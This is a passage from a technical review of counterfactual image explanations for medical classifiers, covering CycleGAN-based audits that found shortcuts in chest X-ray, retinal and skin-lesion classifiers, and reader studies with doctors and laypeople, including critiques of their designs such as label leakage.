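Everything outside the rectangle stays as it was, apart from any smoothing, and the same input always gives the same result.

Kelly and colleagues compared this with GANterfactual (a CycleGAN) and MoPaDi (a diffusion method). They used all three to explain the same classifiers on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. A counterfactual $x'$ counted as a success only if it changed the classifier's decision and its distance from the original was below a threshold $t$. The largest threshold was the 99th percentile of the distances between pairs of images in the collection.

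Their method succeeded for 85% of the brain scans at a perceptual distance of 0.25. On the skin photographs, it succeeded for 67% at a distance of 0.48, and both generative methods overtook it when larger changes were allowed. GANterfactual changed the decision for most of the brain scans, but all of its counterfactuals exceeded the largest threshold for pixel differences. Each was further from its original than 99% of pairs of scans are from each other.

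This is the worst result for preservation reported for GANterfactual, in sharp contrast to Mertes and colleagues' chest X-rays, where they found that the lungs were preserved. The counterfactuals were also unusually similar to one another, which suggests that the generator had learned to turn every scan into much the same image. The cycle loss is supposed to prevent this. Either it stayed high during training, or the nearly identical images contained hidden signals that let the return generator tell them apart. Adding noise to the counterfactuals before translating them back could help distinguish these explanations, but Kelly and colleagues do not report any reconstructions.

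A simpler cause may be that they used GANterfactual's default settings, which Mertes and colleagues had chosen for a larger collection of chest X-rays. A mismatch in brightness alone could produce large pixel differences. The comparison also favours their own method, which changes only the pixels in a rectangle and stops as soon as the decision flips, whereas GANterfactual is designed to make larger changes. It would be fairer to train GANterfactual with a target near the decision boundary.

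Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the method can use only the kinds of disease that appear in its reference collection. The method also keeps the brightness values of the diseased pixels but not their arrangement, so it cannot transfer a texture or the outline of a tumour. If the classifier depends on either, the rectangle may change the decision for some other reason. A rectangle that changes the decision without looking like disease is hard to distinguish from an adversarial example, even though its brightness values come from real scans.

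Even without a generator, outside choices influence the explanation. ReX usually covers pixels with black, which creates images unlike any the classifier saw in training, and a different covering might change the explanation. The results also depend on the reference scan and the shape of the rectangle. Users can at least see these choices, unlike the biases of a trained generator. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether doctors find the images useful.

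## Audits of medical and biological classifiers

Several research teams have used CycleGANs and related systems to find out what working classifiers had learned. The translated images suggested features that a classifier might be using. Because these images can misrepresent the classifier, the value of each finding depends on whether the researchers then confirmed it without the generator.

### Measuring the feature in real photographs

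Diabetic macular edema (DME) is a swelling at the centre of the retina that can cause blindness. A reliable diagnosis requires a three-dimensional scan, but clinics usually screen with an ordinary photograph of the retina, on which doctors look for hard exudates (yellow deposits of fat). An earlier study had trained two networks of the same kind on the same photographs, one with labels from doctors who judged the photographs and the other with labels from the scans. The first had an AUC of 0.74 and the second 0.85. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The second network had apparently learned to use a signal in the photographs that doctors had missed.

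In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) investigated what information in retinal photographs lets networks detect diabetic macular oedema (DME). They trained networks on cropped photographs and confirmed that most of the information lay near the fovea, the dark spot at the centre of the retina, but this did not reveal what it was. They therefore trained a CycleGAN to translate between photographs with and without DME. To keep fine detail, they added a direct path that can carry each pixel from the input to the output, and built the generators from residual layers, which add a change to their input instead of replacing it. They also used an adversarial loss based on the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

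Narayanaswamy and colleagues left the classifier out of this training because a generator trained with it could learn to encode the class directly in the image, a concern for which they cite Chu and colleagues' work on hidden signals. A changed decision is therefore better evidence here than in GANterfactual, which trains its generators to change the decision. On 200 evaluation photographs, translation lowered the classifier's AUC, and repeating the translation lowered it further. If the translation exchanged the two classes perfectly, the AUC would fall from 0.85 to 0.15.

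Repeating the translation up to four times also made the changes easier to see. Hard exudates appeared and the area around the fovea brightened when the CycleGAN added the disease, and both changes reversed when it removed the disease. The change in brightness was too subtle to notice after one pass. Repetition probably works because the objective has no identity loss to discourage further changes, but the generator never trained on its own outputs, so later passes may also exaggerate its errors.

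To test the brightness hypothesis, Narayanaswamy and colleagues drew ten concentric circles around the fovea in the real photographs and measured the average red, green and blue values inside each, which gave 30 numbers per photograph. They then trained two simple classifiers to predict DME from these numbers, from the presence of exudates, or from both.

| Information used | AUC, linear classifier | AUC, small neural network |
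|---|---|---|
| Colour around the fovea | 0.724 | 0.763 |
| Presence of exudates | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Both | 0.814 | 0.822 |
| Original network, from the image | | 0.847 |

Using colour as well as exudates improved performance by about 8 points over exudates alone and nearly matched the original network. This result cannot be an artefact of the generator, because the measurements came from real photographs. But besides the brightness of the fovea, the 30 numbers could also reflect the camera's exposure or how extensive the exudates were, which a yes-or-no label does not record.

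The experiment also shows what information the photographs contain, but not which of it the original network uses, since two classifiers can reach similar AUCs from different features. A more direct test would be to brighten the area around the fovea in real photographs and see how the network's predictions change.

### Editing real X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar classifiers to find out what such networks had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly taken from figures in publications and from websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would predict the label. The second dataset seemed less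 prone to this problem because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain.

CycleGANs trained on the positive and negative X-rays, without using the classifiers, changed the opacity of both lungs, which can be a real sign of the disease. They also added or removed annotations and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and changed the brightness at the edges of the image, which depends on how the patient was positioned.

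These changes show how the datasets differ, so they cannot establish which features the classifiers used. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that the CycleGANs had altered most of the features the classifiers relied on, because the classifiers reliably assigned the translated X-rays to the new class. That conclusion is too strong, since the classifiers could have ignored the letters if the change in the lungs was enough to flip the decision by itself.

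They settled this for individual X-rays by editing them. When they gave a negative X-ray the side marker from a positive one, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The reverse swap lowered the log odds for the positive X-ray by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that no random patch lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker swap did, and that only four raised the negative X-ray's score more than the marker swap did.

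In another test, they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners of the image, where they tend to appear in positive ones. This raised the log odds by 6.57, again more than 996 of 1,000 random patches did. Both tests show that the classifiers can respond strongly to medically irrelevant features. But the p-values compare patches on one image rather than results across many patients, so the tests do not show how often these features determine a decision.

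DeGrave and colleagues estimated the overall effect by testing classifiers on X-rays from other hospitals. Classifiers trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Those trained on the second also did much worse on the first, so collecting the second dataset's images from one region had not solved the problem. The researchers checked several other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also did not close when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs were not the only cause.

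Performance at other hospitals can still depend on shortcuts. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 everywhere, a classifier could keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital by using signs of sex. Shoulder position is another such shortcut, because it differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets. The results from the external test and the edited X-rays do not depend on a generator. The external test shows that much of the classifiers' performance depended on something particular to the training data, and the edited X-rays point to the side markers as one example.

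A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* (2023), checks datasets without a generator or a disease classifier. It uses networks that are each trained to recognise one property, such as sharpness, and tests whether their output separates positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast both did so in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This kind of test can detect differences too diffuse to notice in a translated image, but only in properties someone thought to test, and it does not show whether a classifier uses those differences.

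### Copying the original back in

A CycleGAN may change many features at once, and editing them one by one by hand is slow. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, automated the search for the changes that matter. They accept that the generator may change too much and then restore parts of the original until the classifier returns to its original decision:

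1. A CycleGAN, trained without the classifier, translates the original $x_R$ of class $i$ into a counterfactual $x_C$ of class $j$. The researchers discard the pair unless the classifier gives class $j$ a probability of at least 0.8.
2. An attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output, scores the differences between the two images.
3. The method selects the pixels with the highest scores as a mask $m$ and smooths its edges. It copies these pixels from the original into the counterfactual, which gives the hybrid $x_H=m\odot x_R+(1-m)\odot x_C$.
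4. The classifier processes the hybrid. The mask's score is the rise in the probability of the original class, $\Delta f=f_i(x_H)-f_i(x_C)$.

The method tries masks of different sizes and keeps the one that minimises $|m|-\Delta f$, where $|m|$ is the share of the image that the mask covers and $\Delta f$ is the rise in the classifier's probability for the original class when that share is copied back. Suppose this probability is 0.05 for the counterfactual. Copying back 3% of the image raises it to 0.90, and copying back 20% raises it to 0.97. The small mask scores $0.03-0.85=-0.82$ and the large one $0.20-0.92=-0.72$, so the method keeps the small one.

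For step 2, Eckstein and colleagues adapted several existing attribution methods. One of them, integrated gradients, becomes

$$a=(x_C-x_R)\odot\int_0^1\nabla f_j\big(x_R+\alpha(x_C-x_R)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Each pixel's score is the change the generator made to it, multiplied by the classifier's average sensitivity to that pixel as the original gradually blends into the counterfactual. A pixel therefore scores highly only if the generator changed it and the classifier responds to it.

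In the earlier example, a CycleGAN adds both clouding and electrodes to a normal X-ray. If copying back the clear lung restores the decision "normal" while the electrodes remain, the mask can leave the electrodes out. A viewer then knows that restoring the decision did not require removing the electrodes.

The mask can also leave out features that the classifier does use. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia from either clouding or a printed letter, and a sick patient's X-ray has both while its counterfactual has neither. Eckstein and colleagues copy parts of the original into the counterfactual. Restoring either feature brings back the diagnosis, so the smallest mask shows only one. Copying from the counterfactual into the original would reveal both, because the decision would change only after both had been removed. If the classifier instead required both features, Eckstein and colleagues'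 direction would show both and the opposite direction would show only one.

The tests covered handwritten digits, two sets of drawn shapes, and electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses. The synapses are the most interesting case, because a network can recognise which of six neurotransmitters a synapse releases and human experts cannot. An attribution map's score is the area under a curve that plots the mask's score against its size. This area is large if small masks restore the original decision.

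| | Best map using the counterfactual | Plain difference between images | Best ordinary map | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Odd or even number of triangles | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Which shape is missing | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

On the digits, the plain difference between the original and the counterfactual did as well as any map that used the classifier, so the CycleGAN's largest changes were mostly relevant to the classifier. On the synapses, the plain difference did much worse than the best map, which suggests that many of the largest changes did not matter to the classifier. The comparison with ordinary maps is less fair, because Eckstein and colleagues computed those maps without the counterfactual and then used the counterfactual to score them.

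Copying parts back tests the classifier directly, but the result still depends on the generator, which produced everything outside the mask. If the generator failed to change a feature, that feature is the same in both images and no mask can reveal it. As with ABC-GAN's masks, the real cause could also be a faint adversarial pattern inside the region. If the pattern covered the whole image, though, a small mask would probably fail to restore the decision, and the low score would be a warning.

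Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that discarding failed translations may bias the results towards images the CycleGAN translates well. They add that the CycleGAN may produce only some of the varieties in a class and so miss the features that distinguish the others.

The Funke Lab, which developed this method, followed it in December 2024 with a new version, QuAC (quantitative attribution with counterfactuals). It makes counterfactuals with a StarGAN, a single generator that translates between several classes, according to the lab's *So you've decided to use QuAC…*.

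The lab tested QuAC on artificial images of cells in which proteins clump together to different degrees. Because the true difference between the classes was known, the lab could check the explanations against it. QuAC also revealed previously unknown visual differences between synapses with different neurotransmitters. Success on the artificial cells makes these differences more credible but doesn't confirm them. One could confirm them as Narayanaswamy and colleagues did, by measuring the feature in real synapses whose neurotransmitter is known. One such feature, highlighted in the 2021 paper, is a slight change in the brightness of the synaptic cleft, the gap between the two cells.

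### Comparing different classifiers

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used chest X-rays to test whether the explanations change when the classifier does. In one dataset, they drew a black dot at the centre of most X-rays with pneumonia and a few healthy ones. They report that 90% of the sick patients had a dot, but the counts in their table give 78%. In the other dataset, the condition was fluid around the lungs, and real medical devices such as pacemakers took the place of the dot.

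They trained two classifiers on each dataset. One minimised the average error, which encourages a network to use the dot. The other used Group-DRO, which considers groups such as "sick without a dot" separately to keep a classifier from doing well on average while failing a small group. They then trained a CycleGAN for each classifier, with a counterfactual loss and a requirement that the output stay close to the original.

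A separate network $d$, trained to detect the dot or device, measured whether the counterfactual had changed it. The score is $|d(x)-d(x')|$, where $x$ is the original and $x'$ the counterfactual. A value near 1 means the generator added or removed the dot or device.

| | Dots: ordinary | Dots: Group-DRO | Devices: ordinary | Devices: Group-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity to original (%) | 98.03 | 98.44 | 98.21 | 98.36 |
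| Change in classifier output | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Change in dot or device | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The explanations score almost the same on the usual measures of preservation and changed decisions, but they differ clearly in the last row. Since the data and the generator's design were the same, this difference almost certainly comes from the classifiers. The evidence is especially good because the discriminators compared the counterfactuals with real healthy and sick X-rays, which differed greatly in how often they had dots. This put pressure on the generators to reproduce that difference, yet for the Group-DRO classifier they mostly left the dots alone. The other losses can therefore outweigh this pressure, at least for a small object.

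Kumar and colleagues also found, without using the generator, that the Group-DRO classifiers were more accurate on sick patients without the dot or device and on healthy patients with it, as one would expect if the classifiers relied on it less. The result is less certain for devices than for dots, because the network that detected devices had an AUC of only 0.82. The score also requires someone to suspect a particular shortcut and label it in advance.

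*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions that resemble it, without choosing in advance which features to test. Two classifiers came from smartphone apps, and the others were academic systems or reproductions of them. For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on clinical photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

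The generator $G$ receives an image and the output that the classifier should give for the result. Let $c$ be the requested output and $c_x$ the classifier's output for the original. The reconstruction loss is

$$\|x-G(x,c_x)\|_1+\|x-G(G(x,c),c_x)\|_1.$$

The first term penalises changes when the request matches the current output, and the second is a cycle loss. The method they built on gave the reconstruction loss a weight of 100. They lowered it to 3 because the counterfactuals had to contain differences people could see.

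They also changed the discriminator to compare counterfactuals with all real images. In the earlier method, it compared each counterfactual only with real images that had received the requested prediction, so the generator could be rewarded for copying features common in those images even if the classifier ignored them. The change removes that direct reward, but the generator may still add such features. For example, if dark lesions nearly always occur on spotted skin, a dark lesion on clear skin may look unrealistic, so the generator may add spots. Their claim that every difference between the counterfactuals influences the classifier is therefore too strong.

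The generator made two counterfactuals from each original, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing the two counterfactuals with each other, instead of with the original, cancels any change the generator makes to every image. Two dermatologists rejected images with obvious faults. To compare all five classifiers on the same lesions, DeGrave and colleagues kept only originals whose counterfactuals passed this review for every classifier. This left 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which gave 960 pairs of counterfactuals across the five classifiers.

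The dermatologists described the differences in each pair without knowing which image was which or which classifier the pair came from. They first used their own words, then a list compiled from those descriptions. For every classifier, they mentioned darker pigmentation of the lesion most often. Darker pigmentation usually made a prediction of melanoma more likely, in agreement with medical practice. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier trained only on clinical photographs, when it received dermoscopic images.

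The dermatologists also found differences outside the lesion, including hair, brown spots and pinker skin. The effects varied between classifiers. DeepDerm, another academic system, rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, rated them as more malignant. How often a difference appears is only a rough guide to its importance, because a classifier may respond strongly to a change that the dermatologists barely notice.

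DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about colour by shifting the colours of all 20,260 real dermoscopic images and running the classifiers again. The predictions moved in the directions that the counterfactuals had suggested, by as much as 0.17 on average for DeepDerm. This is the most direct confirmation in any of these audits because it tests the classifiers on real images with one property changed. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (Penzel, 2026) also studies skin-lesion classifiers by gradually changing a chosen property.

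The other findings lack such a check, because no reliable tool could alter a pigment network or most other features without changing something else. In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it always accompanied the more malignant prediction. This could mean that the classifiers are biased against people with dark skin or that they respond to poor lighting, and the counterfactuals do not show which. The colour test does not help, because it changed the hue of the images but not their lightness.

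## Studies with human readers

In DeGrave and colleagues' study, dermatologists described counterfactuals to help researchers audit classifiers. Counterfactuals can also be meant for patients or doctors who want to understand a single decision, and several studies have tested whether they help.

### Predicting what a classifier will decide

Mertes and colleagues tested GANterfactual on 118 people from an online platform, only eight of whom had experience in health care. They randomly assigned each person to see counterfactuals, LIME heatmaps, or LRP heatmaps. LIME divides an image into patches, fits a simple model that approximates the classifier near that image, and highlights the patches that most affect the simple model's output. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) works backwards through the network and gives each neuron, and finally each pixel, a share of the credit for the decision.

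Participants predicted the classifier's decision on 12 X-rays. The classifier was right about six of them and wrong about the other six, so diagnosing the X-rays correctly was not enough to predict its decisions. A slider faded the original into the counterfactual or the heatmap. In a pilot study, people had tended to project their own reasoning onto the classifier, so participants gave their own diagnosis before their prediction. After each prediction, they learned what the classifier had decided.

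The table shows how much better the counterfactual group did, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$).

| | Over LRP | Over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the decision | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing the classifier's reasoning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | not significant |

(In their preprint, Mertes and colleagues give 1.56 instead of 1.55.) The gains in prediction are very large. If scores were normally distributed, a $d$ of 1.47 would mean the average person in the counterfactual group scored higher than about 93% of the LRP group.

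The trust result is harder to interpret. For the comparison with LIME, the paper reports a $t$ of −0.29 and a $p$ of 0.07, but that $t$ would give a $p$ of about 0.77, so one of the numbers must be wrong. It is also unclear whether more trust was desirable, because the classifier was wrong about half of these X-rays and the feedback did not show participants which ones.

### The direction of the change gives the answer away

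If the classifier classifies an X-ray as pneumonia, the counterfactual has to show a normal chest, so $F$ generates it and the lungs clear as the slider moves. If it classifies the X-ray as normal, $G$ generates the counterfactual and the lungs cloud over. Participants had to predict the classifier's decision, which also determines which generator runs.

| X-rays | Classifier's decision | What the slider does |
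|---|---|---|
| 3 with pneumonia, classified correctly | pneumonia | clears the lungs |
| 3 normal, misclassified | pneumonia | clears the lungs |
| 3 normal, classified correctly | normal | clouds the lungs |
| 3 with pneumonia, misclassified | normal | clouds the lungs |

Someone could get all 12 right by answering "pneumonia" whenever the lungs cleared, without knowing anything about how the classifier works. The feedback after each answer would have helped people discover this rule. No such rule was available with the heatmaps, because they mark much the same regions whichever way the classifier decides.

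This possible confound is an inference from the design, and Mertes and colleagues do not discuss it in either version of the paper. They argue that counterfactuals helped by increasing or decreasing the opacity, which shows people how much opacity the classifier finds, and they count this as an advantage. But this information is of little use in practice, since a user normally already knows the classifier's decision and wants to know the reason for it.

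Researchers who study explanations of text classifiers call this problem label leakage. Hase and colleagues, in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), argue that when an explanation reveals the model's output, predicting that output correctly does not reflect the quality of the explanation. They sort the examples by whether the explanation alone reveals the output, measure the benefit within each group, and average the two. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether averaging solves the problem. The method could not be used for GANterfactual in any case, because every counterfactual that changes the decision reveals it, so there would be no group without leakage.

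A simpler solution is to remove the explanations before the test, as Hase and Bansal did in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), their participants studied 16 examples with explanations and then predicted the model's output on new examples without them. On the text task, none of the five kinds of explanation definitively helped. For X-rays, researchers could also show everyone both a clearer and a cloudier version of each image, so that the direction of the change would no longer depend on the model's decision.

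The leak does not directly explain why the counterfactual group also described the classifier's reasoning better, but the scoring of those descriptions has a separate problem. Participants earned points for mentioning opacity in pneumonia and clarity in healthy lungs. Mertes and colleagues assumed that the classifier relied on opacity because opacity defines the class in the dataset. A CycleGAN trained on the same labels would tend to change the opacity even if the classifier relied on something else, and people who saw that change would then give the answer scored as correct. Some participants with heatmaps wrote that the classifier relied on the abdomen or the armpits, which would have been right if it had learned a shortcut there.

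### A similar test with a control group

The GANterfactual study had no group without explanations. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) included one, along with groups that saw counterfactuals, "alterfactuals" or both. Its 131 young adults predicted how a classifier would label eight pictures of shoes as ankle boots or sneakers, half of which it misclassified. An alterfactual keeps the classifier's decision the same but changes, as much as possible, the features it ignores, such as the colour of the shoe. The counterfactuals came from a GAN without a cycle loss.

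Alterfactuals improved predictions over no explanation by 0.79 standard deviations, and combining them with counterfactuals improved predictions by 0.97. The paper reports no significant gain for counterfactuals alone. The combination beat counterfactuals by 0.69, which implies that counterfactuals alone gave a gain of about $0.97-0.69=0.28$, too small to be significant with 33 people per group.

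This result is some evidence that the leak does not fully explain the X-ray result, because these counterfactuals also leaked the classifier's answer. If the shaft of a boot disappears in the counterfactual, the classifier must have called the original a boot. Most participants either did not notice this rule or did not use it. The rule may have been easier to use with GANterfactual, which makes deliberately strong changes, than with small pictures of shoes that changed only slightly.

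The alterfactuals may also have revealed the classifier's prediction, and more directly. Their training rewards images that look like the class the classifier chose, so the alterfactual of a sneaker misclassified as a boot might look like a boot. This would fit the finding that the groups did not differ significantly in how well they identified the features that mattered to the classifier. But Mertes and colleagues point out that people know shoes well and that even the control group identified the relevant features very well, which left little room for improvement.

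### Radiology residents compare four explanations

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, asked 12 radiology residents about a classifier that detects an enlarged heart. Each resident assessed six X-rays, two classified as positive, two as negative and two in between. For each X-ray, they first saw the decision without an explanation, then with a saliency map, a CycleGAN explanation and the researchers' own counterfactual, in random order. They rated their agreement with several statements on a scale of 1 to 5, and each average below is based on 72 ratings.

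| | No explanation | Saliency map | CycleGAN | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the AI made the assessment | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| The changes are related to an enlarged heart | | | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| The images look like a chest X-ray | | | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| The images look like the same patient | | | 4.51 | 4.14 |

CycleGAN did better on realism and on preserving the patient's identity, but it hardly improved understanding. The residents' comments explain why. In 23 responses, they said they could not see a change in the CycleGAN images, and one compared the difference to that between two X-rays of the same person. An image that barely changes will score well on identity, just as a model that returned every input unchanged scored perfectly on reversibility.

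Only the researchers' own method improved understanding significantly more than no explanation, but it was not significantly better than CycleGAN or the saliency map. The test treated all the ratings as independent, although they came from only 12 people, so its $p$-value of 0.018 is not very reliable. The helpfulness result is confusing because the researchers report in the text that 57% of responses chose their method as the most helpful, but their table gives it an average of 0.24, and the averages for the four options add up to only 0.63.

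Several differences between the two methods could explain the ratings. Singla and colleagues trained the CycleGAN without the classifier, whereas their own generator was given a target for the classifier's output and penalized for missing it. For an enlarged heart, 91% of their counterfactuals changed the classifier's output by more than 0.8, their threshold for a changed decision, compared with 43% for CycleGAN. Their method's video also showed the heart gradually changing size, while the CycleGAN video looped over two images. A gradual video might have made CycleGAN's changes easier to see too.

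Their generator also has a different reconstruction loss. For an original $x$ and a reconstruction $x'$, it is

$$\sum_j\frac{\|S_j(x)\odot(x-x')\|_1}{\sum S_j(x)}+D_{\text{KL}}\big(O(x)\,\|\,O(x')\big).$$

$S_j(x)$ marks the pixels of one region, such as the heart. Dividing by the region's size prevents large regions from dominating. $O$ is a network that estimates the probability that a device such as a pacemaker is present, and the last term penalises differences between its estimates for the two images.

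This loss seems designed to keep a pacemaker in the counterfactual, but Singla and colleagues apply it only to two reconstructions of the original, one made by asking for no change and the other by a round trip. Like CycleGAN's cycle loss, it is never applied to the counterfactual itself. In the counterfactuals, their detector found only 52% of the pacemakers it had found in the originals, compared with 40% when they trained with an ordinary pixel loss. For other hardware, the shares were 63% and 32%. The detector is only about 80% accurate, so it may have missed some devices.

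In 17 responses for each generator, the residents also noticed changes in density and other properties unrelated to heart size. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned these as shortcuts. That cannot explain the changes in the CycleGAN images, because the CycleGAN had no access to the classifier. Those changes must have come from the dataset or the generator itself, and the same may be true of the other method.

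### Checking the predictions of a chest X-ray classifier

In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), Cohen and colleagues tested whether latent shift, their autoencoder method, helps doctors decide when to believe a classifier. Two radiologists, with two and 12 years of experience, assessed 240 positive predictions for six conditions. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each prediction twice, once with three gradient-based heatmaps and once with a looping video of the counterfactual change and a heatmap of where it occurred. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

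Ideally, an explanation would raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones. Counterfactuals raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points ($p=0.01$) and in false ones by 0.04 ($p=0.57$), so the gap widened by only 0.11 points. The standard deviations were about 1, so with 240 pairs of ratings of each kind, that difference is little more than one standard error and could easily be chance.

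The results looked better for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. The classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port for a mass, and the counterfactual made this obvious by shrinking the port. One radiologist came to suspect that the classifier was detecting collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them. These examples show how a counterfactual could help a doctor reject a bad prediction, but there are too few to establish how often it does. The study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

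### Reader studies from 2026

Two recent studies used newer generators, but they did not ask people to explain or predict a classifier's decisions. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (Mohr, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested images from a hierarchical VAE as teaching material for 26 medical students and 16 doctors. Participants saw a real X-ray and two counterfactuals of the same patient, and had to pick the counterfactual that showed a particular condition, such as pneumonia. They answered on a slider from 0 (certain of the wrong image) to 100 (certain of the right one) and averaged 67.0.

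This score depends on the participants' skill as well as on the images. When they tried to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs on ordinary X-rays at the start of the study, they averaged 50.6, about what guessing would give. A low score for a generated image of pneumonia therefore does not show that the image is poor.

In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), radiologists rated the realism of mammograms in which a diffusion model had replaced a lesion with healthy-looking tissue. They often gave ratings of 2 or 3 out of 5, but they did so for real mammograms as well. All three radiologists gave the top score to three of the generated images. The researchers did not compare the classifier's predictions before and after the change, because they thought this would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

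### Why these tests do not measure faithfulness

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which concerns language models, distinguishes how well an explanation helps people predict a model from how faithful it is. Each of the usual designs can give an unfaithful explanation a good score:

| What people do | What this measures | How an unfaithful explanation can score well |
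|---|---|---|
| Rate the explanation | whether they like it, find it realistic or feel they understand | It shows what they already believe |
| Predict the classifier | whether they can anticipate its decisions | It gives away the decision |
| Judge the patient | whether they diagnose more accurately | It shows a real sign of disease that the classifier ignores |

The residents' comments show why ratings of understanding can be misleading. In 23 responses about the condition without an explanation, residents felt they understood the classifier because its decision was correct or because they assumed it reasoned as they did. One supposed that it simply measured the width of the heart. A counterfactual with a larger heart would reinforce this belief even if the classifier used something else.

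Diagnostic accuracy is more useful to patients, but it is also an indirect test of faithfulness, because an explanation could help a doctor by drawing attention to a lesion that the classifier had not used. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Those who saw explanations of the AI system's predictions reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those who saw only the predictions. The explanations were not counterfactuals, but a similar experiment with counterfactuals would show whether they help doctors.

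In the earlier example, the classifier recognises pneumonia by a hospital's printed letter, but the counterfactual removes the clouding as well as the letter. A radiologist may approve of the clearer lungs, a layperson may predict the decision from the direction of the change, and a doctor may notice clouding they would otherwise have missed. All three studies would succeed without anyone learning about the letter. A counterfactual that changed only the letter would be faithful, but radiologists asked whether the change was related to pneumonia would have to say no.

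To test faithfulness in a reader study, researchers need to know what the classifier uses. They could show people counterfactuals from two classifiers like those of Kumar and colleagues, one that relies on a black dot and one that mostly ignores it. Participants would say which classifier relies on the dot, or predict both classifiers' decisions on new X-rays shown without explanations. Even realistic explanations could not help them if they looked the same for both classifiers.
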